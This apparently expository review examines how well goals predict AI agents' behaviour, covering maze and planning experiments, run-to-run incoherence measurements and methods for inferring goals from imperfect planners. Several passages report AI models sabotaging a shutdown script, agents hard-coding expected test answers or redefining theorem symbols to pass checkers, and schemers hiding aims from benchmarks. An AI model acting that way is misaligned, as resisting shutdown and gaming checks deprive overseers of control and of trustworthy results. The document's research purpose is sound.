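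The language model was much less drawn to keys than Langosco and colleagues' agents were. It ignored the useless key in most runs, perhaps because its instructions stated the goal, whereas those agents had only rewards to learn from. In both cases, though, someone who knew what had been useful in training would have predicted the detours better than someone who knew only the goal.

### What the model represents

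A wrong move can come from poor planning or from a false belief about the maze. Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's beliefs by training probes on its internal activity just before and just after it reasoned.

One probe predicted what was on each square with about 70% accuracy. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at identifying walls. The model's activity therefore contains a coarse map of the maze. A simpler linear probe reached only 39% accuracy where this one reached 76%, so the map is not stored in a simple form.

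The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from the agent's imprecise representation of the maze, in which case those mistakes would not be departures.

The evidence for this is mixed. On average, about 87% of the agent's moves were right in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. The agent must have used details that the probe missed, so the decoded map is only a rough guide to what the agent believed.

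Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Applied before the agent had reasoned, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%. This suggests that the model represents more than one move ahead, although a probe that detected only the general direction would also beat random guessing, because paths often run straight for several squares.

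Reasoning shifted the model's activity towards the next move. After reasoning, the probe predicted that move correctly 66.5% of the time, but it did worse than before reasoning on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, possibly because the map is no longer necessary once the model has chosen a move.

The researchers also copied activity from a run on one maze into a run on another that required a different move. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always did. The information that determines a move seems to be spread across many layers, so nobody has yet traced how this model chooses a route as precisely as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the Sokoban network.

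### Evidence of comparing moves

A probe would find a map and a plan even if the model followed a rule such as "head for the goal and go round any wall" and never compared alternatives. To show a comparison, researchers would need to find estimates for the moves the model rejects as well as the one it takes. They would also need to show that changing an estimate changes the choice in the way we'd expect if the model were comparing moves.

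Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B and two other models in *Represented but Not Used*. The agent moved through 5-by-5 mazes and saw only the squares next to it and those it had already seen. A probe estimated the value of each of the four moves, based on the distance that would remain to the goal. The probe ranked the moves well even where a wall made the obvious direction wrong.

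The model often did not choose the move with the highest estimate. In 37.5% of situations, the probe ranked a best move first but GPT-OSS-20B took a worse one. The reverse happened in only 0.1%. An exhaustive maximiser with these estimates would have chosen the move with the highest one. The probe, which learned from the correct answers on 1,200 maps, may combine information that the model itself never combines.

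To test whether the values affect the choice, Luo and colleagues changed the model's activity. Pushing it in the direction the probe used for "higher value" had little consistent effect. They then measured how the activity changes when a square switches from free to blocked. Adding similar changes shifted the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. The values therefore seem to influence the choice somewhat, but they don't fully determine it.

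Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar split in the coin game. The part of the agent's network that estimates value gave its highest ratings just in front of the end wall, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points while it reasoned about a maze with a key and a door, and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. The written reasoning therefore helps determine the move, and the changes in preference are what one would expect if the model were weighing options.

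The model also made moves that no sensible comparison would produce. In three cases, it chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked that direction.

The clearest evidence of comparison comes from a board game. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They collected 9,696 pieces of reasoning from 14 models and used another model to list every move and reply considered in them. They then tested two rules for predicting the move each model would play:

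- the first rule applied minimax to all the lines in the reasoning;
- the second scored only the position immediately after each candidate move.

The second rule predicted better for every model the researchers analysed. When only one rule was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512. Deleting the shallow parts of the reasoning also affected the choice more than deleting the deep parts. The models wrote out longer lines of play, but they compared alternatives mostly by the next position, like the paperclip machine that never installs its upgrade.

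### Stronger models and longer tasks

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and Arghal and colleagues ran it with low reasoning effort because at higher effort it often failed to finish reasoning about large mazes. Stronger models do far better on similar problems. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked them to give a complete shortest path or say that none existed. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes. With reasoning turned off, it solved 15, most of them nearly empty.

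Some models' reasoning was visible, and it showed them copying the maze into text, trying a path, backing up when it hit a wall, counting the steps and keeping the shortest path they had found. Rodríguez Salgado calls this brute force and contrasts it with the way people see a route at a glance. This explicit comparison of routes is also fairly close to what an exhaustive maximiser does, on a very small scale.

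The method has the same limits as other searches. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten 20-by-20 mazes, and three of those four had no path. It used up its text allowance before finishing two others. When given pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 failed mostly because it misread the maze, not because it planned badly. It solved 31 of the 100 standard mazes from pictures and 90 from text.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on 360 new planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 within its time limit. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Any valid plan counted, however long, so these results give more support to predictions that a model will reach its goal than to predictions of which steps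 it will take.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with random letters, which makes no difference to the planning programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231, but GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. The meanings of words evidently help these models plan. Relying on those meanings may also have misled the agent about the useless key, which was still called a key although it opened nothing.

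Models do worse when they have to discover the maze or its rules as they go. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their mazes until the agent came near, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions caused a larger share of the failures.

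The newest models still have this difficulty. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models saw only pictures, and nobody told them what the objects did. They succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts, including some in mazes that needed more than 75 actions, and the length of the path had almost no effect on their progress. But neither model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch, where the agent has to stand on the switch and use the "toggle" action to open a gate.

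The models never found out what a switch does, so these failures don't show that they compare plans badly. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times, as if they were keys, and used "toggle" on gates as if they were doors. In these mazes, an agent must stand on a key to pick it up, but Claude Opus 5.5 tried this only 7 times, compared with 570 attempts from the next square. Keys are picked up from the next square in MiniGrid, a widely used set of maze games on which the researchers based their own. Someone who knew MiniGrid could have predicted this mistake, but it can't be predicted from the goal of reaching the exit alone.

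## Language models run many times on the same task: one wrong goal or none

GPT-OSS-20B could take different routes when researchers ran it again in the same maze. Such variation is common because language models usually pick each word partly at random. An exhaustive maximiser would vary much less. If its goal, beliefs and situation stay the same, the same plans score best on every run, so it can vary only among equally good plans. If its goal differs from the one its users intended, it should also pursue that same wrong goal on every run, as the stamp-collecting device would always pursue stamps.

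The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that many warnings about superintelligent AI assume this single-mindedness, which he calls supercoherence. A very capable AI might instead be a "hot mess", as he thinks people are, and act without serving any consistent goal. He ran a small survey in which some participants ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured only people's impressions, so he and others later measured AI models directly.

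### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and split their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far the individual answers spread around that average. The researchers define incoherence as

incoherence = variance / error

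The share of error that comes from variance is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error on every run, and it approaches 1 if nearly all of the error comes from differences between runs. For a set of questions, this share is the total variance across the questions divided by the total error.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and A is correct. We can write A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1), and measure error by adding the squared differences from A. A model that always answers B has an error of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Its average answer is B, so bias² is 2, variance is 0 and incoherence is 0.

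A model that picks evenly among the three has an average answer of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its bias² is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔. Each answer it gives is as far from the average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also ⅔. The total error is 4/3, and incoherence is 0.5.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C, half each | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
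| A, B or C, a third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A 90%, B 5%, C 5% | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.93 |

Pure guessing gives an incoherence of only 0.5, and models that are usually right have the highest values. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its incoherence on that question equals the share of runs in which it is right. The model in the fourth row scores 0.9 although all its mistakes are identical. High incoherence therefore means that a model doesn't fail on every run, but its failures may still all be the same.

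### Thirty runs of every task

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per task from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge;
- coding tasks, in which an agent fixes a problem in real software and automatic tests check the result;
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

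They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. For the multiple-choice questions, they changed the example questions in the prompt between some runs, so part of the variance comes from the different prompts. Their main formula for these questions uses KL divergence instead of squared error, but both gave similar results.

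Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions in every setting. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. But among runs on the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that wavers between two answers is likely to reason for longer, and it could end up with either one. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning the models could do, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that wavering causes both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency.

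Long tasks can also produce scattered failures when the agent's goal stays the same. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes. It completes a 10-step task without error in 90% of runs and a 100-step task in 37%, and its failures begin at different steps. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors from run to run on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not. Among the networks that imitated an optimiser, bias also fell faster than variance as size increased, so larger networks got better at aiming for the right point sooner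 than they became reliable at reaching it.

Averaging several runs reduces incoherence. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the three-answer example, averaging four uniformly random answers would cut variance from ⅔ to ⅙ and incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo one attempt and start another.

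### Consistent errors and consistent goals

A model can make the same error every time without having a wrong goal. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models' estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and in the main test all 15 erred in the same direction on average. Averaging across the models therefore didn't reduce the bias, whereas 15 independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87. A shared mistaken belief or estimation habit explains this more simply than a shared goal of guessing too high.

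Varied behaviour doesn't show that a goal is missing, either. A strong chess program can beat the same opponent with different moves in every game. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an agent succeeds consistently and whether it takes similar actions each time. Hägele and colleagues largely avoided this problem in coding tasks by recording which tests the finished code passed. For open-ended safety questions, however, they measured how much the text of the answers differed, so two wordings of the same view could add to the variance.

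An agent's behaviour may also vary where its goal gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. A paperclip maximiser might answer a chemistry question differently on each run because the answer has no effect on the number of paperclips. Its benchmark results would look incoherent even though its long-run goal stayed the same.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues call this cause of variation indifference. They also identify a second cause, ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings. In one case they describe, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The models largely stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. They had apparently been interpreting an unclear instruction differently from run to run. *On the Reliability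 of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between chance, unclear instructions and differences in an agent's plans.

### Criticisms and replies

The forum writer RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the word "incoherence" suggests more than the researchers measured. A model that makes almost no errors could pursue a harmful goal very effectively, even if nearly all of its errors came from variance. He also read most of the results on model size as showing no change or an improvement. He argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would have unwanted aims.

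One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise term, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of that summary but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein thinks companies are working hard to make their models fail less often, but doing little to affect whether the remaining failures are consistent. If almost all of those failures were due to variance, a model that pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue would not pursue the same one across copies or over time.

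RobertM had also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AIs that hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome. This holds only if the schemer produces that outcome during the test. A schemer that answered every benchmark question correctly would add nothing to bias or variance. One that sabotaged a random tenth of its runs in the same way would have an incoherence of 0.9, as in the fourth row of the table.

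Some commenters on RobertM's post argued that long projects require an agent to keep to its goal, and that companies are building AI to complete such projects. This is compatible with the measurements because they concern only failures. If an agent completes 99 of 100 long projects, its goal predicts the result in those 99 cases, however erratically it fails in the other. For predictions from a goal, the total error therefore matters more than how it divides into bias and variance.

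An agent may also successfully pursue a goal that its developers chose badly. This hardly arose for Hägele and colleagues, whose tasks had clear correct answers. They expect that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error, because better models would make fewer errors of other kinds.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* (2026) says an agent may fail because it loses track of something it read earlier, doesn't look for information it needs, or has the wrong values. Only wrong values would mean the agent's goal was at fault. The post suggests repeating the failed runs, first with the relevant facts placed just before the decision, then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would point to the agent's values. Its author expects few to persist but reports no results.

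### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues tested their models in summer 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions chosen to be clear and leave little room for indifference. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. An even split between two positions counted as two, and a split of 19 to 1 counted as about 1.2.

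The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and its answers included several incompatible accounts of its identity. The low figure for ordinary models doesn't contradict the results on long tasks, because it covers only short questions with fairly obvious answers, and many of those questions resemble the models' training data.

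Graham and colleagues also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data on model size, and most standard measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. The three-answer table shows how this can happen. A model that improves from guessing evenly to 90% correct gives the same answer far more often, yet its incoherence rises from 0.5 to at least 0.9.

Newer agents still vary on longer tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the agent. In a larger set of tasks, an agent based on Claude Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

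A model can also be consistent across runs and still have inconsistent beliefs. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for estimates about places and the smaller areas within them. Even when averaged over several runs, the estimates for the parts did not add up to those for the whole. In 1,000 simulations of a model whose estimates did add up, random variation never produced a mismatch that large. An exhaustive maximiser with beliefs like these could choose differently depending on which estimate it used.

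### Cheating among agents

All these tests ran models alone, but a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what other agents around it have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

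Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and several of them help to separate the causes:

| What the agent knew | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| nothing about other agents or acceptance | 7% |
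| that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests | 44% |
| that it had accepted one teammate's cheat | 96% |
| that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| that an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Part of the jump from 7% to 94% therefore comes from a sentence about how acceptance works. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

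A model with the same weights can look incoherent or consistent depending on its surroundings. If agents cheated at the same rate on every problem, incoherence in the choice between cheating and honesty would be 0.93 for agents working alone and 0.06 for agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

### Whether a fixed goal could produce this

A fixed goal could produce the main result. Suppose an agent gives an accepted submission a utility of 1, an honest report 0.5 and a rejected cheat 0. Working alone, it thinks a cheat has a 20% chance of acceptance, so cheating has an expected utility of 0.2 and it reports the fault. A teammate's success raises its estimate to 90%, so it cheats, even though its utility function hasn't changed. The effect of the sentence about acceptance supports this account, because that sentence gave the agents information without showing them any cheating.

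The account does not easily explain why some agents copied a cheat after learning that an audit had penalised it. An agent that wanted acceptance should have avoided that cheat. An agent that only wanted to pass the visible tests might still copy it, but would also have cheated when working alone, unless it hadn't thought of a way. Not having thought of a way seems to be only a small part of why lone agents rarely cheated, because showing them a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

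Vaid thinks that agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that the record may also show them how to cheat. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. Permission would explain the cheating of an agent with a fixed goal of doing what the people in charge really want, because an accepted cheat is some evidence that they don't mind. But a penalty should then have withdrawn the permission. The cheating that remained is easier to explain by a tendency to copy teammates, whether or not copying still serves the goal. This would resemble the maze agent's habit of fetching a useless key.

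Results on a second problem also suggest that the agents did not simply adopt a new goal. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Most of the effect depended on the agent seeing the earlier conversation, though the notes may have left out useful details.

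Vaid's experiments assigned the records to agents, but agents in real incidents may choose what they see. In one incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have behaved similarly without the board.

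Agents can also respond to the same cheating in opposite ways. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove theorems. One agent found a way to redefine a theorem's symbols so that the checker accepted a trivial proof, and others found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents opposed the cheating by warning others, checking proofs or filing complaints.

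Warnings helped in Vaid's experiments too, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had. Claude Opus 5.5 needed no warning and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat, as one would have predicted from its instructions.

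## Inferring the goal of an agent that plans imperfectly

Explaining Vaid's cheating agents by a fixed goal required inferring that goal from their behaviour. Anyone who doesn't already know an agent's goal has to do the same before using the goal to predict what the agent will do. This is difficult because a goal affects behaviour only through a planner, and an observer usually sees neither the goal nor the planner.

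### Every behaviour maximises something

For any agent, including a robot that only twitches, we can construct a utility function that it maximises perfectly. We list what the agent does in every situation, then define the function to give 1 point whenever it acts exactly as listed and 0 otherwise.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument begins with a collector who prefers red stamps to blue, blue to green and green to red, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with a red stamp, the collector pays to swap it for a green one, then blue, then red again, and has lost three pennies. An agent that never loses in this way behaves as if it maximised expected utility. A superintelligent AI would presumably avoid any such loss that people could spot, so some readers concluded that it must pursue goals in the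 world.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's reply that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour isn't goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that it misses a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also defends a connection, though one weaker than strict implication.

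The stamp collector example shows how both could be right. The three trades are a loss only if the collector cares about stamps and money. If the collector enjoys trading, each trade may be worth a penny, and the mathematics allows that preference. But a collector who cares about stamps and money has a reason to stop, and training that rewards an agent for what it ends up with would also discourage circular trades.

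"It maximises utility" predicts nothing unless an observer restricts the utility functions allowed, for example to simple goals. Suppose an agent chooses between two roads ten times, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. A utility function that rewards the choices themselves can fit any of them. If the observer allows only the goals of lowest cost, shortest time and best view, and each goal favours one road in each choice, at most three patterns fit. A random pattern would match one of these goals at most 0.3% of the time, so a match is evidence for that goal.

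Another restriction is to allow only goals about outcomes. The observer can still fit any single run by giving 1 point to whatever state the agent reached, so the goal has to be tested in new situations. A utility function that merely records ten past choices doesn't predict the eleventh. But if someone blocks a road and the agent reaches the same state by another route, the goal has predicted something that the observer didn't build into it.

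### Why simplicity doesn't separate the goal from the planner

These restrictions work well for an agent that plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. They treat a planner p as a function that turns a goal R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

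The observer already knows the agent's full policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer can't help. The task is to split π into a planner p and a goal R. Any goal is possible, because some planner would always turn it into π, such as one that ignores its goal and produces π regardless.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal by the length of the shortest program that describes both. They then give three absurd explanations that are among the simplest available:

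- a planner that always produces π, with a goal that gives every action zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a goal that rewards exactly the actions in π;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a goal that penalises exactly the actions in π.

These three pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest explanation, whatever that is. Running that explanation's planner on its goal produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the pairs, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

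If a planner p and a goal R explain an agent's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the opposite goal. For example, a chess program that wants to win and always finds the best move plays exactly like one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would work against the person it was trying to help.

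The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human being is longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would include that difference and many others like it.

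People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. An example would be that people who think harder about a decision usually get more of what they want.

Looking inside the planner can also help us infer the agent's goal. In one poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and believe, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards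 or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low. But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that. The variables in a neural network aren't labelled, so researchers have to establish what they represent by experiment.

### An agent that takes the longer route

The small map from the section on route finding shows what such experiments could look like. An agent travels from S to G through A at a cost of 6, although the route through B costs 4. It may be an exhaustive maximiser that values a visit to A at more than the extra cost of 2. Or it may want only a low cost but use weighted A* with a weight of 4, which accepts the route through A before examining B.

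Three interventions separate these explanations, assuming that the roads run both ways:

| Intervention | Agent that overweights its estimates | Agent that values A |
|---|---|---|
| none | through A | through A |
| make the search examine every place before choosing | through B | through A |
| lower the estimate at B from 1 to 0 | through B | through A |
| move the destination to B | straight to B | to A and back, then to B |

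The extra computation lets the first agent find the lower-cost route, while the second agent had already compared both. Lowering the estimate at B reduces B's score from 7 to 3, so the first agent examines B in time. When the destination is B, a trip to A and back adds 2 to the cost, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that values A at more than 2.

The first two interventions require access to the planner, which is rare when the planner is a person but common when it is an AI system. The Sokoban experiments included a version of the first. Extra time stopped the network from pushing its first box too early on some levels, which suggests that it had pushed early because it hadn't finished planning rather than because it valued the quick point for its own sake.

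A third kind of agent, one with a fixed habit of turning towards A, would complicate the results because it would turn that way in all four rows, just like the agent that values A. The maze agent that fetched useless keys could be of either kind. Raising the penalty for taking the road to A would help to tell them apart, because an agent that values A at 3 should stop going there once the penalty exceeds 3, while an agent acting from habit might continue however large the penalty.

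None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. An agent that wants a high cost and plans perversely would also switch to the low-cost route when given more computation, because it would become better at defeating its own goal. We reject this explanation because we assume that extra computation helps an agent get what it wants. The interventions identify the goal only if the observer makes some such assumption about planners.

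### What an observer should conclude from repeated mistakes

Suppose an observer thinks that 10% of agents value A and always go there, and that 90% want only a low cost. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude from one trip through A that the agent values it. If 20% of the low-cost agents plan badly enough to take the longer route, the probability is much lower:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

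After five trips through A, the probability that the agent values A depends on what kind of mistakes the planner makes. If each trip has an independent 20% chance of a mistake, five mistakes in a row are very unlikely, and the probability rises to 99.7%. If instead 20% of low-cost agents have a fault that sends them through A every time, the trips after the first add no information, and the probability stays at 36%.

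Many methods for inferring goals assume that an agent's mistakes are random. They treat the agent as noisily rational, meaning that it can take any action but is more likely to take better ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this assumption can mislead an observer about people, whose mistakes are often systematic. For example, an observer might conclude that someone who smokes every day wants to keep smoking, when that person may want to quit.

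Their alternative includes false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut has a utility of 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café has a utility of 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, so the doughnut is worth 4/4 = 1 and the meal 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and the person sets off for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, then at its door the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person goes in.

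Evans and colleagues call an agent "Naive" if it doesn't foresee this change of mind and "Sophisticated" if it does. A Sophisticated agent may take a longer route to avoid the shop. If that route were seven steps long, the meal would still be worth 10/8 = 1.25 at the start, more than the doughnut. An observer who assumed that both agents planned well and had no bias would conclude that the Naive agent preferred doughnuts, and would find the Sophisticated agent's detour puzzling.

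The method calculates how likely each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, bias and random noise would be to produce the observed journeys, then uses this to update the probability of each combination. In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the longer route. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without the bias gave doughnuts as the agent's preference and treated the café visit as noise.

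Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people what the agent preferred, and 54% said the café. They describe this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The agent was a drawing on a grid and had no true preference, so the comparison can show only whether the method's inferences match people's.

A second experiment more clearly supports the idea that people consider several kinds of explanation. When participants knew nothing about the agent's beliefs or past choices, they explained its odd route by a false belief or an ordinary preference more often than by temptation. For example, some thought the agent hadn't known that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

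### Inferring how far an agent searched

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a limit closer to those of the planners in earlier sections. Their agent can't search all the way to its goal. It works as follows:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may examine. With the main settings, this averages about 38.
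2. It runs a version of A* with some randomness in which state it examines next.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan to the last state it selected, which usually looks promising.
4. At the end of that plan, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again.

The observer runs this process in reverse to infer the goal from the agent's actions. It starts with many hypotheses, each with a possible goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match each new action. Each hypothesis also includes a guess at the agent's search budget, so the observer can attribute a poor move to a short search instead of an odd goal.

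In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It needs to collect two more keys first, but instead it uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. The new method correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, whereas a method that assumed the agent always succeeds would have to rule that goal out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with the standard one, which assumes noisy rationality. The standard method has to calculate the value of each state for every possible goal, which took too long in the larger problems, so they also tested a version that was given in advance the states the agents would visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the agent's actions.

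| Problem | Possible goals | New method | Standard method | Standard method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| keys, doors and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did no better than guessing in the gem and server problems because its calculations hadn't finished. When given advance knowledge, it beat the new method in all four problems. The table therefore shows that modelling a limited planner can save a lot of computation, but not that it identifies goals more accurately.

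The new method's advantage is larger when the methods are compared with human judgement. Eight people watched ten journeys through the gem maze, six of which included mistakes or failures, and estimated the probability of each goal during each one. The new method's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with advance knowledge. For example, after an agent turned back for a second key, the standard method still rated the wrong gem as more likely, because it treats undoing an earlier action as ordinary noise.

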